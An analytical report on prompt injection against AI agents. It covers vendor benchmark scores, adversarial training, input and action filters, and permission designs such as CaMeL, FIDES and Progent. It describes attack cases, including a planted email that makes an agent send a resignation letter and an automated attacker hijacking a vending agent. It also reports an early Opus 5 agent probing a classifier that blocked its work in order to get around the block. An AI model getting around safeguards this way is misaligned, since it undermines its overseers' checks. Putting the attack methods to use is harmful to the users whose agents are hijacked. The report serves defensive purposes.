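Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Buyers of that model should use those results rather than the ones for Fable 5.1. Results for earlier models may not hold for OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Google's Gemini 4 either, because scores can change a lot from one generation to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed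 their stored attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### Who ran the tests, and what they leave out

The September card combines tests by different people using different kinds of attack:

| Test | Who ran it or supplied the attacker | Attacks | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Gray Swan | 1,804 stored attacks from its competitions | Claude and competitors' models |
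| Coding | Gray Swan supplied Shade | 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios | Claude only |
| Computer use | Gray Swan supplied Shade | 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios | Claude only |
| Browser use | Anthropic | 10 attempts at each of 110 scenarios, with attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude only |

Only the stored attacks allow a comparison between companies. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant competitor, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Gray Swan tested Claude without the safeguards Anthropic built specifically against injection, but tested competitors through their public services, which may have had such safeguards. Any resulting bias should have favoured the competitors.

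Other features of the benchmark could favour particular companies. Attacks from a competition tend to work best on the models targeted in it, so Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison. Gray Swan also gives the companies that took part in the published competition the attack data for their own models and for open models. The data helps those companies fix weaknesses, but it also lets them practise for the kind of test on which they are later compared.

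The most important gap in these results is the lack of data on how OpenAI's or Google's models would fare against Shade. Fable 5.1 leads on stored attacks, but against Shade that lead might widen, shrink or disappear. The competitors' figures also come from a company that sells a rival product. Buyers should ask OpenAI and Google for their own attack success rates, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. OpenAI's statement that its models have saturated common tests doesn't provide this information.

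Anthropic discloses more than a single score, including results that make its models look bad. Unlike earlier cards, its July card had no evidence from a live bounty that paid people to attack the finished model. Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5.

An attack success rate also doesn't measure how much harm each success would do or how well the agent does its job. Anthropic reports that every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the browser test was in a low-severity scenario, which readers couldn't learn from the percentage alone. An agent that ignored every email it received would score 0%, the best possible result, without doing its job.

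### What a buyer can infer about its own agents

Large differences on the same stored attacks are good evidence that one model is harder to hijack with known attacks. Scores can also differ widely between models from the same company. In July, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A buyer therefore needs the score of the exact model its agent uses. Some products switch to another model for certain requests, so their buyers need scores for both.

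Turning a test score into a forecast is much harder. A company would need to know how many hostile texts its agents will read and how good those texts will be, and nobody has reliable figures for either. Even with those figures, multiplying them by a benchmark rate would give only an average, which could be misleading.

Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 employees, each with the same assistant, and 0.1% of attempts succeed. This averages one hijacked mailbox per mailing, but the attempts aren't independent, because every assistant runs the same model and reads the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. The 0.1% might therefore mean that one email in 500 works on half of the assistants that read it. Most mailings would then achieve nothing, and a rare one would hijack about 500 mailboxes.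 If the attempts were independent, about 63% of mailings would hijack at least one mailbox. A company with a low average rate should still plan for many of its agents to fail together.

When a buyer has its own configuration tested, some of the attacks should come from a person or program that sees the agent's replies and tries again, because a fixed list of attacks would have the same weakness as the public benchmarks. The testers should report successes by scenario, since a 0.5% average could mean a slight weakness in every scenario or a severe weakness in one. If the problem is confined to one task, the buyer may be able to take that task away from the agent.

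A test in which no attack succeeds can also miss a real weakness. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would still have about a 5% chance of producing no successes, and an attacker with 15 attempts could have up to a 14% chance of getting through. If the 300 attempts covered only three of the agent's tasks, the result would be very weak evidence about a fourth.

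## Can models and filters recognise an injected instruction?

Models and filters now recognise most injected instructions in tests, but a determined attacker can still get past both. Model makers train their models to ignore injections, and a company gets that training with the model it chooses. Filters are separate checks on what an agent reads or is about to do, and a company can buy them from the model's maker or another vendor. Both defences depend on a judgement about what text means, so an attacker can keep rewording an attack until that judgement is wrong.

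### Teaching a model whose instructions count

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy", a way of training models to rank instructions by their source. They created training conversations in which a lower-ranked source, such as the user, added an instruction to the developer's. The model learned to follow both if they were compatible, as with a request to answer in Spanish, and otherwise to carry on as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there. Tool results ranked lowest, and the model learned to ignore any instructions in them.

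The supplier's message reaches the manager's email assistant in a tool result, so a model that has fully learned the hierarchy would summarise the message without forwarding anything.

The hierarchy sets which instruction should take priority, but the model must first identify where each one came from. Ye and colleagues found that models often judge this by writing style rather than by the markers around the text. Training was also limited because researchers prepared the examples in advance, so the model mainly learned to resist attacks that someone had already thought of.

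### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they are still training it and use the successful attacks as new training examples. Human testers can't produce enough varied attacks for this, so OpenAI built GPT-Red, a language model for attacking other models. The company keeps it for internal use because criminals could use it too.

GPT-Red and a varied group of defender models trained at the same time through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each scenario specified which text GPT-Red could alter, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure. The defenders earned a reward when they resisted the attack and completed their original task, so they couldn't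 do well by refusing to read anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red's old attacks stopped working and it had to find new ones.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI found no loss of general ability, and its tests for unnecessary refusals suggested that the model had not become safer simply by doing less.

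Both of those figures measure direct injection, so they don't apply to the manager's inbox. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded against Sol in 3.77% of attempts, about 75 times the direct rate. The rates for the other two versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. Sol was therefore the weakest of the three in OpenAI's own indirect tests, although it was the strongest on Gray Swan's benchmark.

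The 0.05% figure also comes from the same attacker that helped to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI measured it on scenarios kept out of training, so the model had not just memorised the answers. But an attacker that uses different methods might do better, and so might a new version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it kept finding new attacks that beat existing models as it scaled up this training.

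One of those discoveries, made by an early version of GPT-Red, was a class of direct attack that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". The name suggests text that imitates a model's private reasoning, which would fit Ye and colleagues' finding about style. The attacks' success rate fell from more than 95% against GPT-5.1 to less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress can still be uneven, because a rate of several per cent would be far above the 0.05% average, even though OpenAI had known about this class of attack for some time.

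It is less clear whether automated attackers are now better than people. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from Gray Swan's competition, while human testers found one in 13%. But when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it said that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Both claims may be right, because GPT-Red is newer and breaking many scenarios is different from inventing a new kind of attack. Both companies still use human testers.

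### Making the user's request the reference point

An automated attacker that earns a reward for each success may find one trick that works and repeat it. The defender then sees thousands of attacks but learns to resist only that trick. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETA, a training method intended to prevent this. RETA keeps a collection of the strategies used in earlier attacks and gives the attacker an extra reward for attacks that those strategies don't explain.

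RETA also trains a model to reason in writing, after each tool result, about whether its next action follows from the user's request, whereas many defences check whether a piece of text looks like an injection. The manager's request for a summary stays the same however an attacker rewords the email.

He and colleagues tested RETA on two small open models using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Against six kinds of adaptive attack, the average attack success rates were 2.92% and 3.75%, and each kind succeeded less than 10% of the time. The models also kept most of their ability to do the users' tasks, whether or not they were under attack.

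A similar method shows in numbers how developers can stop a model from buying safety with uselessness. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, score each step twice during training. For safety, a model gets 2 points for identifying and refusing an injection and loses 8 if the attack succeeds. For progress, it gets 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. A model that refuses the injection and carries on working therefore earns 3.2 points, while one that refuses and wastes the step ends up at minus 0.5. Obeying the attacker while also advancing the task costs 6.8. (The training software then rescales each part, so these totals show the intended order of preference and not the exact effect on the model.)

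Yang and colleagues also rewarded their attacker for delaying an attack's effect. In its best attacks, the agent worked normally for several steps before going wrong, which makes the connection with the injected text harder to spot. After repeated rounds of attack and training, the attack success rate fell from 36.4% to 4.2%.

Given these results, companies running their own open models could plausibly train in more resistance, although small models in a simulated office are easier to retrain than a large commercial agent. A company that rents a closed model depends mostly on the model's maker for this training. OpenAI says the computing power it used on GPT-Red was comparable to some of its largest training runs of this type, which few buyers could match.

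### Why OpenAI does not expect a complete solution

Seven months before it announced GPT-Red, OpenAI described an automated attacker that it had trained against the agent in its Atlas browser. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), this attacker could test a draft injection in a simulator, study the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before using it. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

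In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the instructions in the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI used attacks like this to train a new version of the browser agent and to improve the safeguards around it.

In the same article, OpenAI said prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It said the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. It aimed to find attacks before criminals did, fix them quickly, and keep making successful attacks harder.

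The GPT-5.6 results are consistent with that view. They show that training can make known attacks succeed much less often, but an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks is not close to a solution, and even 0.05% would not be a guarantee. OpenAI hopes that people will eventually trust an agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. That is a sensible standard for one assistant, since competent colleagues are sometimes fooled too, but it is less reassuring for a company with a thousand copies, because they all have the same weaknesses.

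### Marking untrusted text

The simplest filter changes how untrusted text appears in the prompt, without blocking any of it, so that the model can more easily tell it apart from instructions. One version, called spotlighting, transforms the text to signal where it came from. Another, prompt sandwiching, puts trusted reminders before and after the text. Both cost little and work with models that the developer can't retrain.

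Marking works only if the model follows the reminder. If the supplier's email contains a convincing argument for an exception, the model may ignore the developer's note, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Marking is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

### Checking what the agent reads

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, in this case "clean" and "injected". It can inspect each tool result before the agent acts on it. Anthropic's prompt injection probes do this, and many of the products sold as guardrails do something similar. The classifier doesn't carry out the user's task or use any tools, so an injection can make it mislabel a result but cannot make it send an email.

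Classifiers learn from examples, so they can miss attacks written in a new style. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the attacker's goal looked like part of an ordinary task, without changing the goal, the position of the text or the tool the attacker wanted to use. With PIGuard, a published input filter, the attack success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.3%. With TSGuard, another guardrail, it rose from 8.3% to 54.2%, which was hardly better than no defence. The rate also rose for Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from 6.2% to 20.8%.

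Forty-eight attacks is a small sample, and the researchers were promoting a rival method. But the result is consistent with the EchoLeak attack, which got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way.

In the RETA study, He and colleagues compared seven existing defences, including marking, classifiers and training, on a small open model. On average across the defences, the most successful fixed attack against each one worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the choice of cases. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on 40 cases that they already knew to be vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues and *AutoDojo* also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones.

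Filters can also improve a lot from one version to the next. When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with Claude Opus 4.5, an automated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone. The safeguards from the extension's original launch lowered the rate to 7.6%, stopping only about one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked. The improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. A buyer who knows only that a product "includes injection detection" can't tell how well that detection works.

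### Checking what the agent is about to do

A filter can also inspect the agent's tool calls before the harness runs them. However the supplier's email is worded, the attack succeeds only if the assistant tries to forward the confidential messages. The filter only needs to recognise that forwarding them is not part of writing a summary, even if it can't tell that the email is hostile.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test that runs every time the agent proposes a tool call. The software gives a second copy of the agent the same history, but rewrites the outside text so that it keeps its information and no longer gives instructions. If the second copy proposes much the same action, the user's request probably caused it, and the harness runs the call. If the action disappears or changes substantially, the outside text probably caused it, and the software blocks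 the call.

Two runs of the same agent can differ even without an attack, so the second copy replays the original run's history instead of starting again. The software tries several levels of removal, because removing too much of the outside text would break ordinary tasks and removing too little would leave the attack working. When comparing the runs, it also accepts calls that are worded differently but mean the same thing.

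Fixed attacks never succeeded against AttriGuard in tests with four language models, and the agents lost only about 3% of their ability to do ordinary tasks. Adaptive attackers with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5. They succeeded between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time against the other defences that had done well against fixed attacks. AttriGuard uses about twice as many tokens as running the agent without it, which could roughly double a busy agent's model bill.

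AttriGuard doesn't try to stop attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as the planted apartment listing that wins a recommendation, because they involve no suspicious tool call. It also can't help much when the user has let outside content decide what the agent should do. If a manager tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and the agent will be following the manager's instructions when it carries that item out.

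### What Anthropic's filters add

For Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, testers ran the same attacks with and without filters. The coding and computer-use tests added only the probes. The browser test added auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Auto mode also replaces some human approvals in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All results below are with thinking on.

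| Test and model | Successful attempts, no filters | Successful attempts, with filters | Scenarios broken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 and 15 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 and 8 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |
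| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 and 1 of 129 |

In coding, the probes cut attackers' success rate by about two-thirds for Opus 5 and slightly more for Opus 4.8. In computer use, they cut it by only 28% for Opus 4.8, and attackers succeeded in one more scenario than they did without the probes. A filter's usefulness can therefore depend on the kind of work. When a model already resists nearly every attack, the benefit may be too small to measure. For Claude Mythos 5 in coding, the rate went from 0.45% to 0.41%.

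Gray Swan repeated the coding test for the September card. With probes, the attack success rate fell from 2.68% to 0.39% for Opus 5 and from 9.26% to 2.05% for Claude Fable 5.1, though attackers still succeeded in 18 of Fable 5.1's 40 scenarios. Anthropic had by then begun sending some requests to the older Opus 4.8, so these figures can't be compared directly with July's. But within each test, the probes stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

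The browser results are the most impressive. With auto mode, successful hijackings of Opus 4.8 fell from nearly a third of attempts to a single attempt. A company that can't yet move to a newer model might gain more from turning on such filters than from a small difference between models. But Anthropic only compared having both layers on with having both off, so the figures don't show how much each one contributed. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always has the probes switched on, so its customers would not have faced the 3.70% rate found in testing.

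Another reason for caution about the coding figures is that the July card does not mention training the attacker to evade the probes. The probes therefore probably faced attacks designed only to mislead the model. Attacks designed to mislead both would be harder to stop.

### What zero successes in 1,290 attempts means

The 0% attack success rate in the browser test led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though The Decoder notes that the result depends on auto mode. The testers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in all. Since none succeeded, the true success rate can't be high, but it could still be above zero.

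If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all 1,290 fail is (1 − p)^1290. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.23%, or about one success in 430 attempts. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%, so 0.23% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. The test cannot distinguish a true rate of zero from one in 1,000.

But the attempts were probably not independent. With the filters off, Opus 5 failed about 48 times, all in 11 scenarios. Independent failures at the same rate would have been spread over about 40 scenarios. Ten attempts at one scenario therefore provide less information than one attempt at each of ten scenarios.

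In the extreme case, all ten attempts at a scenario would succeed or fail together. The test would then amount to 129 independent trials, and the same calculation would give an upper bound of about 2.3%. The right upper bound is probably between the two.

Both bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones tested. Anthropic developed the September attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. If it developed the July attacks the same way, nobody had tuned them against Opus 5 with auto mode running. In that case, the zero is good evidence about existing attacks but much weaker evidence about attacks somebody might devise after studying the filters.

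### Why accurate filters still raise many false alarms

Tests of filters usually consist of attacks, but nearly all the text a working agent reads is harmless. Even a low rate of false alarms can therefore produce far more false alarms than there are attacks.

Suppose a hypothetical company's agents process a million tool results a month, ten of which contain an injection. Its filter detects 99% of injections and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless results. Each month, the filter will catch about ten attacks and flag about 5,000 harmless emails, pages and files, so only about one alarm in 500 will be real.

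If the filter blocks whatever it flags, the agents will miss 5,000 legitimate items, some of which may matter. If a person spends three minutes checking each alarm, the work will take 250 hours a month, and after several hundred false alarms that person may not look closely at a real one. To make half the alarms real, the vendor would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.001%.

The arithmetic depends heavily on how common attacks are. An agent that reads messages from the public may receive far more than ten attacks in a million, while one that reads only internal documents may receive none. No company has good figures for this, but a buyer can run the filter on a few weeks of its own past traffic, with blocking turned off, and count the alarms.

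Adding a second filter can raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on how the two filters are combined. Suppose the company adds another filter with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. If either filter can block an item, an attack has to get past both, and the share that gets through falls from 1% to 0.01%. But the number of false alarms roughly doubles, to about 10,000. If an item is blocked only when both filters flag it, false alarms fall to about 25, but the share of attacks that get through rises to about 2%. Layered defences such as auto mode generally work in the first way, so they stop more attacks but cause more interruptions.

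Designers can reduce the harm from false alarms by making the response to an alarm milder. Anthropic's browser classifiers adjust how the model behaves when they detect a possible attack, and a false warning to the model does less damage than a false block. Designers can also check only the few tool calls that could do serious harm, which leaves fewer chances for error. Both choices depend on the false-alarm rate, and the prompt injection results in the July card don't include it.

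False alarms can also lead a capable agent to try to get around a filter. In internal use at Anthropic, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change from an early version of Opus 5. The agent began running the classifier on parts of the change to find out what had triggered it and work around the block. This classifier did not screen for injections, and the agent was only trying to finish its task. But a filter that often blocks legitimate work gives an agent repeated occasions to treat it as a bug to work around.

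### False assurance or higher costs for attackers?

Critics of injection filters argue that they give buyers false assurance. A company that sees a detection rate of 99% might connect an agent to its finance system when it otherwise would not have, and an attacker could then find wording that the filter misses. He et al., who built AttriGuard, argue that defences that learn what hostile text looks like fail to generalise because there are too many ways to say the same thing. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, questions how much faith Anthropic places in auto mode, after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on it that he says works 80% of the time.

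That report concerns a coding agent, while the 0% came from a browser test, so the two results don't contradict each other. They show that a buyer can infer little about one setting from a perfect score in another.

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that an imperfect defence can still be useful. OpenAI wants to make attacks more difficult and expensive. Anthropic emphasises that an attack must defeat both of its layers, one acting on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. If one attack in ten gets past the first layer and one in ten of those gets past the second, one in a hundred gets past both.

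That calculation works only if the layers fail independently, and they may not, even when they inspect different things. An email that gives a plausible business reason for forwarding some files might get past the input filter, and the same reason might lead the action filter to allow the forwarding. If every attack that got past the first layer also got past the second, one in ten would still succeed. EchoLeak got past all of Microsoft's layers in a single attack.

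Whether making attacks harder deters anyone also depends on how attackers can practise. An outsider who repeatedly emails the same company risks discovery each time, but one who can subscribe to the assistant it uses can practise in private.

OpenAI's test of Vendy, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, shows how well rehearsing an attack can work. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, where it could see the agent's tool calls. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. A criminal would rarely have such a close copy, but could buy a popular office assistant and practise on that, because all buyers get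 much the same product.

The vendors' case for using filters is stronger than the case against. Criminals who send the same crude text to thousands of inboxes are unlikely to study each target's defences, and filters that stop two-thirds or more of such attacks will prevent losses. Attacks made with the tools sold in criminal forums are of this sort, as are most of those Google found on the web. For a company that already pays for a product with a filter, turning it on is an easy decision unless it raises more false alarms than the company can tolerate.

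The critics have the better argument about what a company should do next. No published result supports the assumption that a filter will stop a patient attacker targeting a particular company, and the adaptive tests suggest that it won't. A security team can ask whether it would give the agent the same access without the filter. If not, the company is relying on the filter to prevent a loss it could not accept, and the agent has too much access.

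## Can permissions be set so that an injection does little harm?

Permissions can be set so that an injection does little harm, at least for tasks whose steps somebody can foresee. An agent with no means of sending email can't leak a file by email, however persuasive the injected text is. Permissions also limit the damage from attacks that filters fail to recognise. The simplest limits have almost no drawbacks. Researchers have also built systems that track where each piece of data came from, which allow an agent to do more without supervision. In tests, however, agents have completed fewer tasks with these systems, often far fewer.

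### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

Least privilege means giving an agent access only to the data and actions its current task needs. To summarise the morning's messages, the manager's email assistant needs to read them, but it doesn't need to send or delete mail or open last year's messages. Telling the assistant in the prompt not to send anything isn't enough, so the company should enforce these limits outside the model by leaving the sending tool out of the harness and giving the assistant a read-only login to the mail server.

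A list of permitted tools can still be too broad. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, so the payment would go through, but renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends tying permissions to the task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. It also suggests judging an agent by the most serious action it could complete before someone else has to make a decision.

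Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers designers a quick test. An agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

The rule extends Willison's three conditions for data theft to other harmful actions.

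The manager's assistant has all three properties. To remove A, the company could let the assistant process mail only from trusted senders. This would block the fake supplier's message, but it would also block real enquiries from new customers, and an attacker who took over a colleague's account could still send mail to the assistant. Removing B would leave an inbox assistant with nothing worth summarising, though it suits a separate agent that does research on the web. Restricting C is usually the most practical choice. The assistant could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person had checked the draft.

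An injection could still make that assistant leave an urgent deadline out of its summary. Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the worst outcomes, not misinformation in an agent's answer. It also warns that people may approve a dangerous action without looking. The summary can also carry data out through an image link, as in EchoLeak, so a company that restricts C has to control what the program displaying it can load.

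The rule applies to a whole session because untrusted text stays in the model's context. An agent may swap one property for another mid-session if the swap blocks the attack. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the open web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The Rule of Two is easy to apply, and a company should probably start with it. But it is coarse, because one outside email makes the whole session untrusted. An agent asked to find a document and send it to someone will often need all three properties, and then a person has to supervise it. More elaborate designs are meant to reduce that supervision by tracking each piece of data separately.

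### How CaMeL carries out a request

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. One has the tools but never sees untrusted content, and the other reads untrusted content but has no tools. In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a system called CaMeL.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with an example from the paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

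The planning model receives this request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name    = reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
file    = fetch(name)
send(file, to=address)
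```

Here `reader` is the second model. A piece of ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program:

1. It finds the notes and stores them under the label `notes`, without showing them to the planning model.
2. It passes them to the reading model, which returns a document name and an address. An injection in the notes can make this model return the wrong answer, but the model has no tool for sending anything.
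3. It records that both values came from the notes, and that the choice of file depended on one of them. It can also record who may read each piece of data.
4. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy. For example, the policy might always allow a search but allow an email only to a known address, and otherwise ask the user.

This program will look up one set of notes, fetch one file and send one message, whatever the notes contain. An injected command to delete the user's files does nothing, because no line of the program deletes files. The program fixes its commands before the hostile data arrives, which makes it the closest thing agents have to the parameterised query that stops SQL injection.

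### What a hostile value can still change

The attacker can't add a step to the program but may be able to choose the values it uses. Suppose an outsider has edited the notes and put a different address beside Bob's name. The reading model returns that address and the program runs as written, so only the policy can keep the file from the attacker. The interpreter finds that the address came from the notes and isn't a known one, so it asks the user whether to send the file. If the user clicks "yes" without checking, the attacker gets it. Willison's original pattern had no such check and would have sent the file without asking.

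The attacker could instead change the document name in the notes to that of the salary file. The program would then send that file to the real Bob, and a policy that checked only the recipient would allow it. A policy that also checked who may read the file would block it if someone had recorded that Bob may not read it.

Some programs contain a choice, such as sending a message now if the notes call it urgent and otherwise saving a draft. The content of the notes then determines which happens. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this "branch steering" and point out that CaMeL permits it because both branches were in the plan from the start. CaMeL also doesn't stop a false statement in the notes from reaching a summary.

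The interpreter's records can have gaps too, because a value may keep its trusted label even when untrusted data decided whether the program would change it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two ways to leak information past it, one of which relies on an error that the attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexible types and error handling make such leaks hard to rule out, and proposes writing the plans in a simpler language designed for security.

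The guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL protection and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack, a workplace chat service. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The agent that queried the database and the one that coordinated the work kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a plan that included the attacker's email.

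Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests of five models with 949 attack cases each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels. The strongest models benefited much less, because without CaMeL none of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% worked on Claude Fable 5. These were fixed attacks, so for the best models the argument for CaMeL rests on what it guarantees against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

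### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's planning model has to write the entire program before any data arrives. FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model choose each step after the previous one has finished. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both designs as versions of Willison's two-model pattern, because both keep untrusted text away from the planning model.

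FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other can list the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were. Its permitted readers are those on both lists, or in symbols:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read a contract, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read some notes on it, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

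The software can then enforce two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if everything that influenced the action is trusted. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy would limit the damage even if an injection took control of the agent, because the attacker would not be allowed to read the information.

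When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides the text behind a variable name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text, or have an isolated model summarise it. The planning model can also open the variable, but then its session becomes untrusted and the policy may block its next actions.

If the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planning model can't know whether it needs the calendar without information from the emails. In FIDES, the isolated model reads them and may answer only "yes" or "no", which is too little room for an injected instruction. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details and the planning model passes them to the calendar without reading them. An outsider could still add a false meeting to the calendar, but couldn't use the email to make the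 agent forward files.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies on. However, the researchers had labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so forgetting a label leaves a gap in the defence.

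FIDES normally checks its policies just before a tool call and treats the agent's answer to the user as harmless. To stop an attack like EchoLeak, a designer would have to check answers too, which Costa and colleagues say the design allows.

### Rules written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that a company can add to an existing agent. Rules set which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. An ordinary program checks each call before it reaches the tool and blocks any that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

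In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Because these rules would allow calls that were previously forbidden, Progent requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a new rule limits posts to that name. This rule only removes options, so it takes effect automatically.

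One of the recent emails then tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. This injection may fool the agent and even the model that writes the rules. But a rule allowing the forwarding would give the agent a new permission, so it too would need approval.

A solver, a program that works through logical formulas, checks whether a policy change needs approval. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. The agent therefore can't gain permissions unless someone approves them.

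Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, Progent doesn't record where a value came from. In the request about Bob, the first rules might allow email to any address, because the user didn't give one. If an attacker had altered the notes, a new rule limiting email to the attacker's address would count as a reduction in permissions and take effect without approval. The same rule would need approval if the first rules had allowed no email. Progent's protection therefore depends heavily on how strict the model makes the first rules.

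With GPT-4o, that first set lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% without any later changes. With changes allowed, the rate fell to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues automatically approved every increase in permissions to imitate a careless user. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, so the burden on that person may be tolerable.

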